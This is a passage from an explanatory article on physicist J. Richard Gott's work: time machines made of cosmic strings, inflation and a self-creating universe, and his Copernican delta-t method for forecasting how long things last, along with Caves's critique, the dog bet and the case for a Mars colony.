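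Shlaer and Tye do not think a singularity would rule out the machine, since string theory allows some kinds, but they expect a single photon to stop it. A photon near the strings would be drawn into the time loop, where it would complete infinitely many circuits in no time at all and gain energy on each one. That energy has to come from the strings, which would bend and slow down before the loop could form. A photon would always be available, because the cosmic microwave background fills all of space with them. Shlaer and Tye calculated only the photon's motion, and they offer the bending of the strings as a plausible inference. Krasnikov (2022), in *A causality preserving evolution of a pair of strings*, argues that a mild singularity could always form and prevent the time loop.

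Quantum theory allows negative energy in places, so Hawking went beyond his theorem. He argued that the energy of empty space would grow without limit near the boundary and destroy any time machine. This led him to propose that the laws of physics do not allow closed timelike curves to appear. He called this the chronology protection conjecture and said it "makes the universe safe for historians".

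In *Can the Universe Create Itself?* (1997), Gott and Li-Xin Li, then a graduate student at Princeton, answered with counterexamples. They had found a quantum state for a simple spacetime with time loops in which the energy of empty space is zero everywhere, so nothing builds up at the boundary. Cassidy and Hawking conceded that a build-up of energy "does not enforce chronology protection", but suggested that the number of possible quantum states falls to zero as a time loop begins to form. Gott and Li replied that this would imply a negative entropy, which has no clear physical meaning. The conjecture remains unproved, and settling it probably requires a theory of quantum gravity. The case against a working string machine is still strong because it also rests on Hawking's theorem and the photon argument.

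### How the universe began

Gott's 1974 antimatter model, an early attempt to find out what came before the big bang, grew out of an exact solution he had found for the gravity of a tachyon. A cone of gravitational waves trails behind the particle like a sonic boom, and a matching cone closes in ahead of it. The energy arriving in front balances the energy lost behind, so the tachyon keeps a steady course. The solution is the same forwards and backwards in time, which suited a model that ran in both directions from the big bang. Gott has dropped the model, but he told StarTalk that the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, may briefly have behaved like a tachyon in the early universe. He also mentioned a recent proposal by the physicist Neil Turok in which the big bang acts as a mirror and the antimatter universe is our reflection.

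His bubble universe of 1982 has lasted better. It gave inflation a smooth ending and had a consequence that astronomers could test. Space inside a bubble curves like a saddle, as in the open universe Gott already favoured, and how much it curves depends on how long inflation continues there. If the bubble's interior expands by a factor of about 10²⁹, the density of matter today should be a few tenths of the value that would make space flat. Much more inflation would leave space looking flat. When Gott explained this to Andrei Linde in 1982, Linde said that if the universe turned out to be open he would still believe in inflation, but would have a headache in the morning, because the amount of inflation would have to be just right.

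In 1997, Gott and Li still preferred the open version and expected two forthcoming satellites to settle the question. Ripples in the microwave background should be strongest at a multipole of about 350 in an open universe and about 200 in a flat one, where a higher number means smaller patches of sky. The satellites found the peak near 220. If we live in a bubble, it must have inflated for longer than Gott thought, and its curvature is too slight to have been detected.

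The bubble idea does not explain where the inflating space came from. Arvind Borde and Alexander Vilenkin had argued that inflation of this kind must have had a beginning. Vilenkin proposed that the universe appeared from nothing by quantum tunnelling, the process that lets a particle cross a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. Gott and Li objected that a universe of zero size with zero energy would violate the uncertainty principle. They thought the tunnelling must have started from a tiny oscillating universe, which would itself need an explanation.

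Gott and Li proposed that the universe began in a time loop. Inflating space keeps producing new inflating regions, and they supposed that one of these regions curls back in time and becomes the region from which all the others grew. The universe would then have no first moment, just as the Earth has no easternmost point. Every event in the loop has others before it, yet the universe is not infinitely old, and the loop ended long ago. They argued that if inflation produces infinitely many regions, such a loop should occur somewhere unless its probability is exactly zero. A weak point of this argument is that the probability is zero if chronology protection holds.

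The loop might also explain why time has a direction. Maxwell's equations allow light waves to travel into the past as well as the future, but we only see waves that travel into the future. Gott and Li found that their model is consistent only if all waves do so. The loop would also be at absolute zero and contain no particles, so the universe would emerge from it in a highly ordered state and then become more disordered, as ours has. Gott admits that this is a "post-diction" rather than a prediction, because the direction of time was already known. He counts the self-creating universe as one of about six ideas for how everything began.

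## How did he come to estimate humanity's future, and does the method work?

In the summer of 1969, between his time at Harvard and Princeton, Gott visited the Berlin Wall on a holiday in Europe. The Wall was then eight years old. In *A grim reckoning* (Gott, 1997), he recalls wondering how long it would last, although he had no special knowledge of East-West relations.

His visit was not timed to the Wall's construction or demolition, so he assumed that he was seeing it at a random moment of its existence. That gave him a 50 per cent chance of being in the middle half of its life. At the start of the middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life is over, so its future is three times as long as its past. At the end, three quarters is over, so its future is a third as long as its past. Gott told a friend that the Wall had an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years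 later, in November 1989.

### The delta-t argument

One correct forecast at even odds proves little, but it encouraged Gott to publish the method. In *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects* (1993), published in *Nature*, Gott applied it to the human race. The reasoning, which he calls the delta-t argument, extends the Copernican principle from space to time.

Let *t*p be the time something has lasted so far and *t*f the time it has left. If an observer arrives at a random moment, the fraction of its life already over is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The future is at least *Y* times as long as the past whenever that fraction is no more than 1/(1 + *Y*), so

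probability that *t*f ≥ *Y* × *t*p = 1/(1 + *Y*).

With *Y* = 1, the formula gives an even chance that the thing will last at least as long again. For *Nature*, Gott used the 95 per cent level that scientists usually expect, which leaves out 2.5 per cent, or 1/40, at each end. The probability is 1/40 when *Y* = 39 and 39/40 when *Y* = 1/39, so there is a 95 per cent chance that the future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past.

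*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so Gott estimated that it would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Human spaceflight was 32 years old in 1993, so he estimated that it would continue for between 10 months and 1,248 years. He finds it sobering that the range for our species resembles the one expected for a mammal. Mammal species last 2 million years on average, and from their record alone one would expect a randomly chosen species to last between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years. The match is weak evidence for the method, though, because Gott's ranges are so wide, with the upper limit always about 1,500 times the lower.

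Others had reasoned from our place in history to our likely extinction before Gott did. His 1993 paper cites earlier work by the philosopher John Leslie and the physicist Holger Nielsen, and the physicist Brandon Carter had made the argument before them in largely unpublished lectures. Gott illustrates their reasoning with two urns, one holding balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other 1 to 1,000. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws ball number 7 should conclude that the urn is 100 times more likely to be the one with 10 balls. Carter and Leslie argued that, in the same way, being among the first hundred billion or so humans should make us raise our prior estimate of the odds of early extinction.

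Gott's version requires no initial odds. Monton and Kierland point out in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* that it can therefore make a pessimist more hopeful, which the Carter-Leslie argument never does. As far as they know, Gott was the first to argue in general that the longer a process has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue.

### How the forecasts turned out

On the day his paper appeared, Gott found 44 plays and musicals listed in the *New Yorker* and telephoned each theatre to ask how long its show had been running. Gott (2007) reports in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that 40 had closed, all within the 95 per cent range, and that the other four had passed their lower limits. He also checked the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. Assuming nobody stays in office past the age of 100, the rule was right for 295 and wrong for 17,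 with one undecided. Whichever way the last case goes, the success rate will be just over 94 per cent.

| Forecast | Age at the time | 95 per cent range for the future | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Marisol*, a play | 7 days | 4 hours to 273 days | 10 days |
| *Cats*, a musical | 3,885 days | 100 days to 415 years | 2,663 days |
| Bill Clinton's presidency | 127 days | 3 to 4,953 days | 2,795 days |
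| Conservative government in Britain | 14 years | 4.3 months to 546 years | 3.6 years |
| Chicago White Sox without a World Series title | 79 years | 2 to about 3,080 years | 9 years |
| Human spaceflight | 32 years | 10 months to 1,248 years | 33 years so far |

Gott does not use the rule when the timing of an observation is special. Wedding guests, for example, have come to see a marriage begin, so they cannot treat that day as a random moment in the marriage. He also does not apply the rule to the universe, because intelligent observers could appear only long after the big bang.

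He also prefers to use actual records where they exist. The terms of earlier presidents implied that Clinton would serve between 72 and 4,295 more days, and adding the constitutional limit on terms changed the range to between 226 and 2,796. All three ranges were correct, but the ones based on more information were narrower. Gott compares his rule to a telescope with poor resolution, which can place a source in the right part of the sky but can't show exactly where it is.

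Such wide ranges are easy to get right. A stricter check is how much probability the rule gave to what actually happened. Glanz (2000), in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, describes how Gott made the White Sox forecast for him in 1996. The team won in 2005. The rule had put the probability of a win by then at only 10 per cent, whereas assuming that every major-league team has an equal chance each year gives 26 per cent.

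### Caves's objection

That comparison comes from Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico who read about Gott's method in the *New Yorker* in 1999. Caves (2000) complained in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that Gott "rejects as irrelevant the process of rational, scientific inquiry".

Caves accepts the delta-t argument for someone who finds a thing in progress and has no idea how old it is. Such a person can fairly say that there is an even chance of its being in the first half of its life. But Gott knew that the Wall was eight years old. Once the age is known, Caves argues, the forecast depends on the prior, meaning the probabilities one gave to the possible total durations beforehand. The age only rules out totals shorter than itself. If *S*(*t*) is the prior probability that something of this kind lasts at least a time *t*, then

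probability that *t*f ≥ *Y* × *t*p = *S*((1 + *Y*)*t*p) / *S*(*t*p).

This equals Gott's 1/(1 + *Y*) for every age only if *S*(*t*) is proportional to 1/*t*, so that lasting twice as long is always half as likely. Human lives do not follow that pattern. For a woman turning 50, Gott's rule gives an even chance of reaching 100 and a one-in-three chance of reaching 150. Caves's most extreme example is a prisoner who knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes and sees that it has run for 20. The rule gives the prisoner a two-in-three chance of at least 10 more minutes and a one-in-three chance of at least 40.

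Gott's rule can be right 95 per cent of the time without having a 95 per cent chance of being right about something whose age is known. Suppose that every dog lived exactly 12 years. On any given day, about 95 per cent of dogs would be between 0.3 and 11.7 years old. Gott's range would be correct for all of these dogs and wrong for the rest, so once a dog's age was known, the chance of it fitting the forecast would be either 100 per cent or zero.

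The results for the shows and the world leaders therefore confirm that 27 May 1993 was an ordinary day, on which few things had just begun or were about to end. They do not establish the odds for one particular thing whose age we know, such as the human race. Gott also cites more relevant evidence, a study of 2,256 leaders by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, which found that time already in power was the best predictor of how much longer a leader would last. This supports his general idea for politicians, though not the exact odds in his formula.

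### The bet on six old dogs

Caves proposed a bet. He collected the birth dates of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department, had the list notarised, and picked out the six that were more than ten years old. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 on each dog that it would not live that long, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. If Gott trusted the rule, he could expect to gain $500 per dog, or $3,000 in all, with an 11 per cent chance of losing money overall.

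Gott declined the bet. Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) quotes him as saying "I don't do bets". He also objected to the choice of the oldest dogs, arguing that they are special by definition and that the rule applies to a dog picked at random or to all 24 together. He expected the 95 per cent range to hold for at least 22 of the 24, since only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, were young enough to outlive their upper limits.

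Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, reports that all six old dogs had died without reaching twice their age, so Caves would have won $6,000. Gott's expectation for the whole group was reasonable too, but he concedes much of Caves's point in his reply. If a dog's age can make it special, anyone who knows the age has to ask whether it does, and that takes some knowledge of how long dogs live. Gott had noticed the same pattern in people. He calculated that his range would hold for 96 per cent of people alive in 1993, but less often for the very young and the very old.

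### What if nobody knows the usual lifespan?

Gott and Caves disagree less about cases where such knowledge is missing. Gott told Glanz that the formula may be the best estimate available "in cases where your prior information is weak", and gave as an example how long intelligent species last. Caves agrees that the rule is the best choice for something with no identifiable time scale.

Gott's defence relies on a puzzle that the statistician Harold Jeffreys published in 1939. A traveller arrives in an unfamiliar town that numbers its trams from 1 upwards, sees tram number 100, and tries to estimate how many trams there are. Jeffreys gave each possible total *n* a prior proportional to 1/*n*, which makes a total between 10 and 100 as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. If the town has *n* trams, the chance of seeing number 100 is also 1/*n*, provided *n* is at least 100. Multiplying the two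 gives 1/*n*², and adding up the possibilities gives a probability of 100/*N* that the town has at least *N* trams, so there is an even chance that it has 200 or more. Gott's rule is the same formula with years in place of trams.

Caves replies that the calculation ignores the fact that something that lasts twice as long is twice as likely to be in progress when an observer happens to look. This cancels the factor of 1/*n* for seeing that particular tram or age. Gott answers that the correction matters only if one knows the typical duration. Otherwise, he argues, Jeffreys's prior is still the right one for things found in progress. Caves reaches the same forecast by starting from a prior of 1/*T*², where *T* is the total duration, and applying his correction. They disagree mainly about how often the typical duration is unknown. Caves thinks that most of Gott's examples have obvious time scales,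 such as a human generation or a performer's career.

The philosophers Monton and Kierland defended Gott's main point in 2006. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two that have been erupting, one for 10 minutes and the other for 10 years. Most people would expect the older eruption to continue for longer. They also think Caves was wrong to accuse Gott of claiming a universal rule, since Gott had said that data on a thing's longevity should take precedence. The philosopher Elliott Sober had objected that a biologist without data should collect some. Monton and Kierland reply that nobody can collect data on some questions, and that a person may still make a forecast in the meantime.

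They are less impressed by Gott's argument for the prior itself. He defends Jeffreys's prior because it agrees with the Copernican principle, which is circular if the prior is supposed to support the principle. They prefer a proof by the physicist E. T. Jaynes that this prior is the only one whose forecasts do not depend on the date or the scale of time. Monton had earlier been much more critical. In *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), he and Roush called the argument self-refuting and objected that it assumes humanity will not last for ever.

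Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, reject Gott's argument for another reason. Astronomers can average over large regions of space because these look alike, but the future will not resemble the past, and it may have no end. They write that calling the present typical is like leaving a football match at half-time because the score is typical enough. This is a strong objection to claims about our place in cosmic history, but a weaker one to Gott's forecast for humanity, which assumes only that the present is a typical moment in the history of one species.

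Caves's objection is the more serious one for that forecast, because we do know something about the relevant time scales. We know how long other mammal species have lasted, and we know of dangers, such as nuclear war, that earlier species did not face. Gott's range is a reasonable starting point for someone who sets all this aside. The 95 per cent figure is based on assuming that ignorance, and nobody has measured how often intelligent species survive.

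### One planet or a billion

Gott also applies the tram puzzle to planets. Everyone so far has been born on the first planet that humans have lived on, which is like boarding tram number 1. By Jeffreys's formula, the chance that humans will eventually live on at least *N* planets is 1/*N*. The chance of settling a second planet is therefore one in two, and the chance of settling all the habitable planets in the Galaxy, which Gott puts at a billion, is one in a billion.

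He uses the same reasoning to explain why we have met no extraterrestrials. If most intelligent observers lived in galactic empires, we would probably be in one too, so a significant fraction must still be on their home planets. In 1993 he wrote that the odds are against our colonizing the galaxy because "living things usually do not live up to their maximum potential".

The even odds for a second planet come from counting planets equally. If one counts people instead, a small settlement on Mars would hardly affect anyone's chance of being born on Earth, so our being here would be no evidence against it. The argument is stronger against a galactic civilisation, whose population would far outnumber ours, although it still depends on the prior.

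In 1997 Gott answered people who hoped that new technology, including intelligent machines, would give our lineage a far longer future. If a discovery in our own time guaranteed the lineage a billion years, almost all of its observers would live after the discovery, and each of us would probably be one of them. He told these optimists to ask themselves, "Why am I not an intelligent machine or genetically engineered?" The argument works only if those machines would be observers in the same sense as we are, and if we can reasonably treat ourselves as random members of the whole lineage.

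### A colony on Mars by 2051

Gott concluded that humanity should settle Mars while it still can. He feared that governments would stop paying for spaceflight, as China had once abandoned its sea voyages. Spaceflight was 45 years old when he made the calculation in 2006, so by his rule, it had an even chance of lasting another 45 years, until 2051. A colony would therefore have to support itself by then.

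Gott argued that a Mars colony would need no more launches than NASA had already made. Its Saturn V rockets and space shuttles had put about 10,500 tons into low orbit. The engineer Robert Zubrin had calculated that 140 tons in orbit could deliver 28.6 tons to the Martian surface, so 10,500 tons could deliver about 2,150. Gott allowed 50 tons for each of eight settlers and another 101 tons for transport and emergency return vehicles, 501 tons in all. With four children per couple, the eight could become 8,000 people in 300 years and 8 million in 600. They would live ten metres underground for protection from radiation, which he estimated would still shorten their lives by about six years on average.

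The launch figures are plausible, but maintenance is probably a bigger difficulty than tonnage. Eight people would have to repair or replace every machine that kept them alive, using only Martian materials, and Gott does not show how. Twenty of his 45 years have passed, and nobody has travelled to Mars.

The case for a colony does not depend on his formula, because anyone who thinks a catastrophe on Earth is possible has a reason to want people living elsewhere. Centauri Dreams' *Odds on the Human Future* (2007) quotes Monton as agreeing that self-sufficient colonies "should be a major priority" and adding that we should not be fatalistic about Copernican forecasts, because we can act to improve our chances. Gott told StarTalk that Carl Sagan, who had given ten reasons for going to Mars in a book, wrote to him that survival might be the best reason.

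Neil deGrasse Tyson objected in that conversation that a civilisation able to make Mars habitable could also deflect an asteroid or repair the damage it had done to the Earth, with less effort. Gott replied that a colony needs only a few founders, who would do the rest of the work themselves, and that whatever destroys us may come as a surprise. He compared the sceptics to passengers on the *Titanic* who would not get into the first lifeboats because the ship seemed more comfortable. Tyson said the only argument he could accept for a second planet was the possibility of an unforeseen danger.
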